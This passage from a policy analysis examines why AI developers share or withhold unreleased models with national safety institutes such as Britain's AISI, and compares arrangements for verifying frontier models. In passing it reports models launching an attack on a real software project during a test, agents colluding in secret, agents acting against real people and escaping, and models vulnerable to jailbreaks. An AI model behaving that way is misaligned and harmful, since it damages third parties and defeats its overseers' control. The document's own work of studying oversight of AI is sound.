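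It is harder to measure how much developers share out of goodwill, because a government that already receives models has less reason to pass a law demanding them. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in summer 2026 that he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*. OpenAI and Anthropic later promised a parliamentary committee that they would act on a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's representative said it could stop training or deploying a model, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw one if the evidence was convincing. These promises require little of the companies until a warning arrives. Anthropic would also judge the evidence itself, and both companies said they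 could not always switch off a model that another firm was hosting.

Cooperation can also protect a developer's access to a market. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly volunteered documents about the summer's incidents to the European Commission, though neither company has said so.

### What sharing costs

A developer earns nothing from a finished model while waiting for a tester. Developers rarely say how much a day of delay costs them, but the short testing periods they allow suggest that they care about the cost.

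Sharing also creates a risk of leaks, which are more serious when access is deeper. Anthropic has given government researchers non-public configurations, early safeguards, data from its classifiers and internal security information, according to eWeek. If leaked, this material would help criminals get around the safeguards or rivals copy them.

A test can also embarrass the developer. On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published findings about Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during an AISI test. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model started the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models. Institutes can reduce this embarrassment by leaving out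 names. According to Raconteur, AISI tested 22 models anonymously and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anonymity protects the companies, but it prevents customers from knowing which model is weakest.

Minval Politika reported that the American government imposed its export restrictions on Anthropic in June after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards. A developer might therefore worry that a tester's finding will reach a government and lead to restrictions, as well as hurt its business.

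Each additional institute also takes up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to set up access, answer questions and respond to findings. If two institutes run much the same tests, the second adds little.

Finally, sharing a model with a foreign agency may offend a developer's own government. Politico wrote that the White House's September request forced companies to choose between refusing AISI and displeasing the Trump administration. A company could expect displeasure even without a request. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

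### A simple calculation

These gains and costs fit into one inequality. A developer shares its model when

b + qM > ct + pL + h

- b is the value of the testing to the developer, including flaws found early, credibility and goodwill.
- q is the chance that refusing will lose the developer a market, and M is what that market is worth.
- c is the cost of a day's delay, and t is the number of days.
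- p is the chance of a leak, and L is the loss it would cause.
- h is the cost of defying the home government.

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose the testing is worth 5 to the developer. A 14-day test costs 0.2 a day, or 2.8 in total, and a 1 per cent chance of a leak that would cost 200 adds 2. If no government applies pressure, q and h are zero and the developer shares, because 5 is slightly more than the total cost of 4.8. A request from the home government then adds a cost of 8. Later, the foreign country passes a law that creates a 20 per cent chance of losing a market worth 50, which adds 10 to the value of sharing.

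| Situation | Gains from sharing | Costs of sharing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure from any government | 5 | 4.8 | Share |
| Home government asks the developer to withhold | 5 | 12.8 | Withhold |
| The same request, plus a foreign law | 15 | 12.8 | Share |

In the first case, extending the test from 14 days to 16 would raise the costs to 5.2 and change the decision. If the test caused no delay, the costs would fall to 2. An institute that relies on goodwill therefore has a strong reason to work fast, or to test while the developer is waiting for something else.

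In the second case, the developer would withhold the model even if AISI eliminated all delay and all risk of a leak, because sharing would still bring a gain of 5 at a cost of 8. The foreign law works only if the developer expects the government to enforce it. If the market is worth 50, the developer must put the chance of losing it above 15.6 per cent. The home government could respond with a binding export ban, which could easily raise h above 10.2 and lead the developer to withhold again.

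The inequality treats sharing as all or nothing, although a developer can supply a model late or with its safeguards on. It also covers a single decision, but developers and institutes deal with each other repeatedly, and how one test went can affect the next decision. It has no separate terms for bad publicity or duplicated work, which would have to count as reductions in b. A fine would need its own term, equal to the chance of the fine multiplied by its size.

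The inequality also includes only what matters to the developer. If a test prevented an attack on a hospital, most of the benefit would go to people outside the company, so a developer could rationally withhold a model even when the public would gain greatly from the test. Some managers care about that benefit for its own sake, which would raise b. Nobody outside the companies knows the real values, so outsiders can use the inequality to identify changes that would make sharing more likely, but not to predict what a particular company will do.

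### Competition between developers

The calculation also depends on what rivals do. If every leading developer waits two weeks for a test, customers have no better alternative. If one rival skips the test, some customers will leave, and each day of delay becomes more expensive for the companies that still wait. If the daily cost rises from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, the delay costs 4.2 and the total rises from 4.8 to 6.2, so a developer that was willing to share its model now withholds it. That raises the cost of delay for the remaining companies and can lead more of them to withdraw.

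The events of September 2026 are a poor test of this idea. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra around the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI had probably agreed to AISI's testing before it knew what Anthropic would do.

OpenAI has offered other evidence that it resists competitive pressure. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, one of the company's policy executives, told MPs it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough". This shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay that its rivals avoid, but OpenAI already knew that the model had a serious problem. It would have less reason to wait for a foreign tester who might find nothing.

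A common rule would remove the disadvantage by making every developer wait. Several companies say they want one. At a parliamentary inquiry in February 2026, where executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence, technology companies said they would welcome more harmonised standards worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a US-led global testing framework. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

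These statements fit the theory, since a company that would like to be more careful but fears losing customers should want rules that bind its rivals too. Companies also risk little by making them while the American president opposes such rules. Large companies may have another motive, because they can afford compliance more easily than smaller competitors.

A common rule puts developers on equal terms only with rivals it also covers, so American developers could still complain that a Chinese company releasing open weights did not have to wait. In 2026, however, the best closed models were still months ahead of open-weight models in cyber capabilities, so a two-week test would use up only a small part of their lead.

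### The complaint that institutes' methods differ

OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes do not use standard methods, according to Raconteur. The article quotes neither company, so it is unclear how strongly they object or which differences bother them.

The complaint is partly reasonable. If each institute wants its own access settings and report format, the developer has to repeat the same work. It may also get different scores for one model and have to explain the difference to customers. But a developer that dislikes a result can always blame the method, and complete standardisation would make it easier to train a model to pass the tests.

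The institutes reply that they are working on the problem together. NIST said in 2025 that the American centre and AISI were working towards best practice in measurement and standards. The two had also researched OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems together, so one round of testing served both governments. AISI welcomed the companies' accounts of that work, partly because they included lessons on making such collaboration more effective. The Network's testing guide of July 2026 was a further but limited step.

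Institutes could address most of the complaint by standardising the paperwork while keeping their test questions different. A developer would then prepare only one set of accounts, documents and model versions. Different questions are still useful because the two sets used on GLM-5.2 gave stronger evidence than either institute could have produced alone.

### Choosing the lightest tester

A developer that can choose its tester may prefer one that works quickly, asks for little and publishes little. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, so developers have more choice than they used to. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet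 them. If a company also chooses the external tester who checks its judgement, the check may add very little.

Recent cases show that developers have room to favour lenient testers, though none is publicly known to have dropped a tester for being too strict. The White House accord lets each company select its own auditor, and Anthropic chose Accenture, a business partner, as its first embedded evaluator. ITPro reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations similar to AISI but not to AISI itself. Nationality explains that choice at least as well as leniency does.

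Developers may choose demanding testers because a lenient test is less useful to them. Investors and customers have little reason to trust a tester that never finds anything, and the developer doesn't learn of any problems it can fix. OpenAI chose METR and Apollo Research, both experienced at finding bad behaviour in models, which suggests that it values demanding testers, at least when it controls the terms. The temptation to choose a lenient tester is stronger when the audience cannot tell testers apart. For example, a hospital that sees only the words "independently evaluated" would treat a three-day check the same as a three-month investigation.

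### Delaying a launch in strict markets

Developers can also avoid a strict tester, at least for a while, by not releasing a model in its country. An older case shows how withholding a model can become a bargaining tool. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images and text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was "unpredictable". Meta mainly objected to privacy law. Giving its reason publicly let European officials know what they would have to change and encouraged European businesses to blame them for the model's absence.

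The 2026 talks over the EU's access to Mythos also involved bargaining, though the American restrictions in June meant that Anthropic could not end the delay whenever it liked. Some of the delayed releases that the Centre for the Governance of AI counted in the EU and Britain may have been attempts to influence regulators, but companies also need time for legal checks and may lack the computing power to launch everywhere at once. The evidence of bargaining would be stronger if a developer named a condition and launched soon after the government met it.

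The threat works best against small countries. In the invented example, a foreign government needs qM to exceed 7.8 to outweigh the home government's request. A country whose market is worth only 5 to the developer could not reach that even if it were certain to ban the company. The developer would lose little by leaving, while local businesses would lose a useful tool and the government its chance to test the model. The EU has more bargaining power because its market is much larger.

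### When the home government asks for the refusal

A company may refuse a tester because it dislikes the delay, because it fears a leak, or because its government asked it to. A foreign institute can address the first two concerns with a faster or more secure test, but little besides diplomacy or law can change a government's request.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the two apart.

| Evidence | Points to the company's own choice | Points to the home government |
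|---|---|---|
| Date of any government request | After the company had decided | Before the company decided |
| Other developers in the same country | They keep sharing similar models | They stop at about the same time |
| The company's treatment of other testers | It also refuses testers at home | It refuses only foreign testers |
| What happens once the request ends | The company still withholds | The company soon shares |

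The first and last kinds of evidence are the most useful. The third is weaker than it seems, because a company might favour domestic testers for its own reasons, such as fear of breaking export rules. Letters between officials and the company would be more useful still, but governments seldom publish them.

The public evidence does not settle Anthropic's reason in the case of Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* gives the American request as the cause, while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports only that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

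Some refusals will fit neither column. After the June export restrictions, an American developer could have decided to keep a new model in the United States without being asked, because it feared its government. A journalist or parliamentary committee would find no request, even though the company would otherwise have shared the model.

After the request was withdrawn in October, developers could share models with Britain without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and OpenAI did so with GPT-6.2 Astra. This is partial evidence that OpenAI's own concerns about delay and leaks were not enough to stop it from sharing once the political risk had fallen.

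## The arguments for and against national evaluation

Developers consider their own gains and losses when they decide whether to share a model, and much of the danger falls on other people. That gives governments a reason to want tests of their own, but those who call for "sovereign" AI often want different things. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, describes calls for exclusive control over frontier technology, for domestic capability and for stricter rules on foreign products, all under the name of AI sovereignty. In testing, the word runs three things together:

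- The ability to test: the state has the staff, computing power and test questions to examine a model and judge the result for itself.
- The legal right to test: a developer must give the state access even if it would rather not.
- The authority to act: the state can make a developer repair, delay or withdraw a model, or can stop organisations at home from using it.

A state can have the ability to test models, the right to obtain them, or authority over their release without having the other two. AISI is among the most capable public testers, but it has no right to obtain a model and no authority over its release. The European Commission has both powers, yet the EU obtained Mythos 5 through negotiation, three months late.

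Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, set a higher standard in October 2026, when he said that a technology is sovereign only if a country can test it, modify it and develop it further. A country without control of a model's weights is "hostage to someone else giving you a black box", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). A country could not meet this standard by having an institute test closed foreign models. It would have to build its own models or use open-weight ones.

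### The arguments for

Politicians most often argue for national evaluation on grounds of accountability. Frontier models expose a whole population to risk, the argument goes, and whoever decides how much risk is acceptable should answer to that population. Voters can remove their own government but not a foreign company or agency, so their government needs its own evidence. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies could not be left to "mark their own homework" and that checking them was "the job of democratic institutions". Andy Burnham said in November 2026 that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street.

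However, a government can answer for a decision without running the tests behind it. Ministers act on intelligence from allies, and Parliament still holds them responsible. They need advisers who can tell a good test from a bad one, but that takes fewer people than running a full institute. A national test also does little for accountability if the public never sees the result, as with the American review under Executive Order 14409.

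Australian officials have stressed their country's dependence on foreign technology. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that its access to the best models was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". The agency was learning about escaped AI agents largely from the media and voluntary conversations. Chris Crozier of the defence department said it could not work with offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*. If a government needs to know what frontier models can do, it should find access that nobody abroad can cut off.

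A national institute doesn't guarantee access to frontier models. AISI was the best-funded public tester in the world when Anthropic left it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. Bradshaw suggested hosting models in Australia and perhaps forcing companies to give the government early access. Local servers would help if the connection failed, but an American developer would probably still have to obey an American order to switch the model off. The worry about dependence on foreign developers is a better reason to train people to test open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw weights that a government has already downloaded.

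A more practical reason for national tests is that languages and laws differ between countries, and foreign testers have little reason to check how a model handles local ones. A model that behaves well in English may behave badly in Telugu. The Network's joint exercises support this concern, since AI judges were less reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili than in most other languages. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, argues that India has no body dedicated to independent testing of the models released to its users. It also calls for independent checks on military AI that could influence decisions about using force, so that the armed forces need not rely on the seller's own tests.

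But universities and companies can find many local problems after release using public access, and local experts can write tasks for a joint test, as Kenya's did. The most severe dangers also vary less from place to place. For example, a model that can break into widely used software threatens every country that uses that software. Local conditions therefore justify building local testing skill, but they are a weak reason to give every country access to models before release.

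Another argument is that several testers can find problems that a single tester would miss, since each has blind spots, if their tests differ. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says government institutes also have national security information that developers lack. On 26 November 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for other countries to join in testing models before and after release because the risks are shared, according to Boursorama's *Bailey, gouverneur de la Banque d'Angleterre, appelle à une initiative internationale*.

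An extra tester adds more if it differs from the others. Institutes that run the same public benchmarks on the same restricted version of a model tend to miss the same things. A single international team could use varied tests without the expense of ten institutes. But countries would be less likely to share secret security information with it, which is still a reason for some national testing.

Skill in testing may also bring influence and business, because states that can design good tests help to write the standards, and their companies can sell the same skills abroad. The AI Security Institute says it works with others "to shape global policymaking", and NDTV Profit reported that Burnham had pitched Britain as an "honest broker" between nations. The Indian article warns that India could become a "rule-taker" as standards emerge from Pax Silica (an American-led initiative), the United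 Nations and a Chinese-led organisation.

Forecasts for the AI assurance industry, which checks that AI systems are trustworthy, are too imprecise to support much of an argument. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted more than 524 British firms in the industry. They added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the roadmap forecasts over £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain deals with the barriers to AI adoption. Another government report, described in Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*, forecast £6.5 billion for 2035. *Assuring Growth*, by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, cites a world market of $276 billion by 2030, but that figure includes security, authentication and risk management. Tests of unreleased frontier models are probably a small part of any of these totals.

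The argument that national evaluation gives a country influence is better. Several other institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, though no government required them to. But a country can gain that sort of influence by doing one thing very well, without testing every frontier model itself.

### The arguments against

When Sunak announced the British institute in 2023, critics said it might slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. The worry about duplication is stronger when there are many institutes. Few people can test frontier models well, and every institute needs a core group of them, so each new institute may weaken the others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

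The supply of staff isn't completely fixed, though. Helen Wilson, an official in Australia's industry department, told the parliamentary inquiry that Australians working in Silicon Valley had already come home to work at the Australian AI Safety Institute. Some of them might never have joined a foreign institute. Governments can also specialise, as Singapore has partly done with multilingual tests and AISI with cyber ranges. These remedies help rich countries most, because poorer ones will find it harder to match Californian salaries.

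CEPA also warns of a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes. If each test takes two weeks and every government wants its own, the public waits longer for useful models, and so do the defenders who could use them to repair software. But the delays accumulate only if the tests run one after another, and a tester with no power over release cannot impose a delay. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The objection about delay is therefore strongest if many states can each hold up a release until their own test is finished.

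The American government has argued on security grounds that fewer organisations should have unreleased models, because a model without its safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands and each additional tester creates another chance of theft or accident. A senior official wanted American systems secured before partners received new models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If ten institutes each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Accidents happen even at an experienced institute. AISI found in August that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people.

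Testers can work through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which makes theft of the model much less likely, though it would not have prevented the incident at AISI. Delay also harms security, because a foreign government that learns late about a new hacking ability has less time to protect its systems. The risk of giving testers access is a good reason to set security standards for them and limit their number, but not to choose them by nationality.

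A government could also use its tests to serve trade or industrial policy, by favouring domestic models or keeping out foreign ones. Governments want their own companies to succeed, and testers have to make many debatable choices that outsiders often cannot check. IFP, an American think tank, lists questions that the American government needs evaluators to answer, including how far American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones, what that lead means for export controls, and whether foreign models contain backdoors. These are reasonable questions, but a tester that answers them is supplying evidence for trade policy. The American centre both examines the industry and advocates for it, which adds to the suspicion that its findings serve policy goals.

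An institute can reduce suspicion of bias by choosing its benchmarks before it sees the results and publishing enough detail for others to repeat the test. Testing by several countries also helps, because a biased verdict stands out when others disagree. Neither remedy works for classified tests of closed models, where the suspicion is most serious.

If national rules diverge, developers can choose among them. A company may launch first where testing is light, and a government may relax its own rules if models arrive late. Competitors can then feel pressure to withdraw from stricter tests. Keeping national testers but agreeing on a minimum standard would answer much of this objection, and Al Bannai asked for both independent reviews and common benchmarks. Closing the national institutes wouldn't end the problem, because companies could still choose among private auditors.

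Lastly, national testing may give the public false reassurance. People hear that a government institute has tested a model and assume it is safe, but the institute cannot make the developer fix anything, and no test can prove a model safe. GlobalCapital's August 2026 editorial, *The UK needs better AI governance*, complained that British regulators had warned in March about AI agents secretly working together, months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done so, yet Britain had no framework for acting on the warning. The warning matches OpenAI's disclosure less closely than the editorial suggests, because the quoted passage dealt with markets and negotiation. According to Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, Narayan said in September that testing was not enough and that countries must also build their defences.

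Bailey's reply is that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before turning to regulation, according to *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026). On this view, a government that legislates first may regulate the wrong thing. Test results also help developers repair flaws and defenders prepare. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said that a British monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. But a test without legal power achieves very little when a developer rejects a finding and defenders cannot protect themselves. AISI's public statements, such as its November letter to Burnham, have also offered little reassurance.

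### Which kind of sovereignty the arguments support

| Argument | What it supports or counts against |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Supports the authority to act, with enough ability to judge other people's tests |
| Dependence on a foreign government | Supports the ability to test open-weight models; a legal right helps less if the home government forbids access |
| Local languages, laws and infrastructure | Supports the ability to test |
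| Several testers catch more | Supports the ability to test in several states |
| Influence and industry | Supports the ability to test |
| Scarce staff | Counts against a full testing ability in every state |
| Delay | Counts against separate authority to hold up a release |
| Security | Counts against a right to deep access for every state |
| Trade policy | Counts against national authority based on secret tests |
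| Choosing among rules | Counts against separate rights and authority without a common minimum |
| False reassurance | Counts against ability alone, and so supports the authority to act |

Most of the arguments for national evaluation support giving governments the ability to test models. Only the accountability argument directly supports giving them the authority to act, and it does not require every state to run its own tests. Most of the objections concern separate national powers over access to models and their release. A government could therefore accept many of the arguments on both sides if it trained its own testers but shared rules with other countries.

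The objection about false reassurance is harder to reconcile with that compromise. It applies to the British arrangement in particular, and its natural remedy is more legal power. If Britain alone gained that power, the objections about delay and divergent rules would become stronger.

### States with no frontier developer

India has felt the effects of dependence. Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*, reported that Anthropic had given Mythos to several Indian agencies, including CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, before American restrictions on foreign users cut them off. On 13 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in the IT ministry, was still citing American export controls and said India was negotiating with Washington and the companies. The Commerce Department had already lifted the June directive by then, so ending a formal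 ban evidently doesn't restore access automatically.

In the meantime, CERT-In practised with other models, which it believed had about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos' capability, according to Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too*. It used them to find and fix flaws in Indian software and to prepare secure procedures for a stronger model. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reported that the agency gained access to Mythos in autumn 2026 for tests in an isolated environment with limited data.

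These tests use Mythos to examine Indian software and do not evaluate Mythos itself. India obtained a useful defensive tool, but not necessarily an independent judgement of whether the model is dangerous. The institute that should supply such judgements has been slow to start. The ministry announced it in January 2025 and was advertising for a director in May 2026.

The United Arab Emirates has chosen to buy the best closed models while building open-source ones. Its Technology Innovation Institute first built models to compete with the leading large language models, then turned to smaller, specialised systems. The country can examine its own models as deeply as it likes, but it depends on foreign developers for the strongest ones. According to Chatham House, other middle powers are making a similar move towards domestic computing and open-source models because of the legal risks of relying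 on American providers.

In Europe, Britain wants to cooperate but keep the option of acting alone. Narayan said Britain would work with allies but "go further" where its public's safety required it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. He did not explain what going further would mean if an American company refused to share a model.

African and Latin American officials appear much less often in this debate. Kenya belongs to the Network, and Brazil has an institute according to CEPA, but neither country is prominent in the arguments over early access. Their absence matters because the states that take part will choose which languages, harms and access rules a common standard covers.

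A small state has little chance of forcing a developer to hand over an unreleased model, because its market is worth too little. It has much more authority over how its own institutions use AI. Al Bannai said AI that makes decisions in hospitals or traffic needs more scrutiny than AI that writes emails. A health ministry can apply that principle by barring hospitals from using a foreign model until local experts have tested it in the local language. Krishnan said the most sensitive Indian code would have to stay on computers inside the country. A state can take either measure without US government approval or access to the model before release.

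This approach doesn't protect a country from people abroad who use the model to attack it. Small states need warnings about this danger from governments or developers with earlier access. Shared findings would probably help these states more than a national institute that has to wait for the public release.

### What AISI should do next

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access to unreleased models. They reason that this access depends on goodwill, that the September dispute showed how quickly it can fail, and that AISI has skills it can use without such access. They accept that its early tests have been valuable and have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

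They propose that AISI support Britain's assurance industry. Its Inspect software could become the standard tool for companies, charities and public bodies, which would lower the cost of starting a testing firm. AISI could also help set requirements for "sovereign assurance", in which domestic firms check AI for critical infrastructure. Sovereignty here means the ability to do these checks domestically, though that ability would belong largely to private companies. The government would have to widen AISI's mandate, which now centres on security research.

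They also want AISI to do more research on subjects such as verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. It would work with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. They think AISI could act as an honest broker on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that verification tools, which could help governments pace AI development, would give Britain international leverage and a new industry. The claim that Britain could have an important piece of that leverage "within just a few weeks" is hard to believe, since foreign governments and companies would first have to trust the tools and agree to use them.

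The proposal would make AISI more resilient, but assurance research is a poor substitute for testing models before release. Britain could not have used such research to learn, before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, how quickly the model could break into a simulated company network. AISI also pays less than private companies, so the chance to examine unreleased models may be one of its main attractions for staff. If it loses that work, it could lose some of the expertise that makes its advice on assurance valuable.

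An institute that helps British firms win contracts would also have a conflict of interest when it sets the requirements they have to meet, and might go easy on their methods. The UK Accreditation Service could keep the two roles apart by making each certification decision without pressure from AISI. AISI would also need to avoid writing requirements that only British firms could easily satisfy.

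The government seems to want both kinds of work. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to companies and other countries, and the Budget provided £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not give a separate figure for testing. If AISI's staff doesn't grow with its duties, it will have to choose between the two. It would do best to keep the early tests that nobody else in Britain can run and leave routine assurance to private firms.

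### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Better evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Institutes could measure how often a second tester finds something important that the first one missed. Developers could disclose how many days each test delayed a release. Governments could record leaks and accidents by type of access, and economists could check the forecasts for the assurance industry against actual sales. Evidence could also show whether strict rules drive models away, although companies have an incentive to exaggerate the effect.

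Who should decide which risks a population bears is a question of values, which evidence cannot settle. In September, an American official said the United States could go first because the developers were American, which was a claim about entitlement. Someone who thinks the people exposed to a danger have an equal right to examine it will reject that claim even if American testers are excellent. How far a government may use a safety institute to help its own industry is also a question of values.

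Many disputes involve both an estimate of risk and a judgment about how to act on it. Suppose two governments agree that a further test would delay a model by ten days and have a 2 per cent chance of revealing a serious flaw. One might release the model at once because hospitals could use it, while the other might wait because an attacker could use the flaw to close those hospitals. A third institute could improve the 2 per cent estimate, but the governments would still have to decide how much delay it justified.

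## Verification arrangements compared

States can divide the work of testing frontier models in five main ways. Each state can test for itself, the developer's home government can test first, one state can accept another's test, several can test together, or an international inspectorate can test for all of them.

### The five arrangements

When countries test models separately, each government negotiates access or requires it by law, as Britain and the EU do now. It judges the results by its own standards and acts within its own territory. Usually only governments with large markets or skilled testers get access. A government that finds a flaw has no duty to warn the others.

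The American review under Executive Order 14409, combined with the White House's reported request of September 2026, came close to a home-government-first arrangement. Under such an arrangement, home officials see the model first and can ask for repairs while few people have it. Other states get access late or never, and they cannot tell whether the home agency missed a flaw or found one and kept quiet. An intelligence agency that discovers a new hacking method has a reason to keep it secret, because it may want to use it.

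With mutual recognition, a developer submits its model for testing once and other states accept the result. This saves time and requires fewer skilled staff, but no second tester checks for anything the first one missed. The arrangement would also be lopsided because most closed frontier models are American. In practice, other countries would accept American results and have few of their own to offer in return.

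In joint testing, several institutes examine the same version of a model and read the same logs, as AISI and its American counterpart did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Each government keeps its own powers. But the developer and its home government have to trust every participant, so the group will probably stay small or get less access to the model. Testers who plan their work together may also overlook the same things.

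An international inspectorate would have its own staff and a right of access under a treaty. It could serve countries without their own institute, but it would be of little use if the United States or China refused to join or hid a model from the inspectors.

| Arrangement | Who gets the model | Who sees the results | Who can act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national tests | Each state that can obtain access | That state and the developer | Each state at home | Small states get nothing, and developers repeat the same work |
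| Home government first | Home agencies, then perhaps others | Home agencies, which choose what to share | Home government before release, others afterwards | Other states learn of a danger late or not at all |
| Mutual recognition | One recognised tester | The tester, with a summary for the others | Each state at home | One mistake passes into every country |
| Joint testing | A small group of institutes | All members of the group | Each state at home | Secrecy keeps the group small, and members share blind spots |
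| International inspectorate | Inspectors, under a treaty | Inspectors, who report to member states | Member states, after a report | A powerful state refuses, hides a model or ignores the report |

### How many testers it takes to find a flaw

To compare the arrangements, suppose a tester has a 60 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in a model that has one, and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on a sound model. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often an institute finds a serious flaw.

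| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One tester finds the flaw | Assumed | 0.6 |
| At least one of three independent testers finds it | 1 − 0.4³ | 0.936 |
| The same, if the three act as one half the time | 0.5 × 0.936 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.768 |
| At least two of three independent testers find it | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ | 0.648 |
| Others learn of it from one tester that publishes 70% of what it finds | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
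| Others learn of it from three such testers | 1 − 0.58³ | 0.805 |
| At least one of three testers raises a false alarm | 1 − 0.95³ | 0.143 |
| At least two of three raise a false alarm | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ | 0.007 |

Three testing institutes are much better than one if they work differently. If they share blind spots half the time, they lose half of that advantage. A single international team would have to raise its detection rate from 0.6 to 0.768 to match three institutes with that much overlap.

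Under mutual recognition, the chance of detecting a serious flaw stays at 0.6. If the recognised tester publishes only 70 per cent of its findings, other countries learn of fewer than half of the serious flaws. With three independent testers that each publish the same share, other countries would learn of about 80 per cent, because one tester may publish a finding that another withholds.

Under a home-first rule, the home agency tests a model before release and foreign institutes test it afterwards, so some flaws may be found only after release. If there are two foreign institutes and each of the three testers independently has a 0.4 probability of missing a given flaw, the probability that the flaw is found only after release is 0.4 × (1 − 0.4²), or about 0.34.

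Extra testers also produce more false alarms. Suppose five models in every hundred have a serious flaw. A single tester would catch three of them and wrongly flag about five sound models. Three testers would between them catch 4.7 on average but wrongly flag between 13 and 14. If any one of them could stop a release, about three-quarters of the delays would be mistakes. If two had to agree, they would catch 3.2 flawed models, slightly more than a single tester, and wrongly flag fewer than one sound model. A sensible rule might therefore let one alarm trigger a closer look but require a second institute to confirm the flaw before anyone delays the model.

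### Aircraft certification

Aviation is an example of recognition between two strong regulators, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under an agreement in force since 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's home territory certifies a new aircraft, so the FAA leads on Boeing's aircraft and EASA on Airbus's. The other authority then validates the certificate, concentrating on new features and differences between the two sets of rules.

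In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving wrong data from a sensor. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American experts and regulators from nine other jurisdictions, including China, reported that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function and that the safety assessments had not consistently kept up with design changes. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

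The European and Chinese regulators had accepted the American certificate but could still ground the aircraft themselves. China did so on 11 March 2019, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then did its own review and let the aircraft return on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work. The agreement survived, but Europe now accepts American certification less readily. EASA's director told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency would involve itself more deeply in American projects.

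In AI testing, as in this case, a few companies build the products, their home government has the best access, and company staff do much of the checking. Foreign governments that accept an American verdict on a model should therefore keep enough skilled testers to question it, as EASA did.

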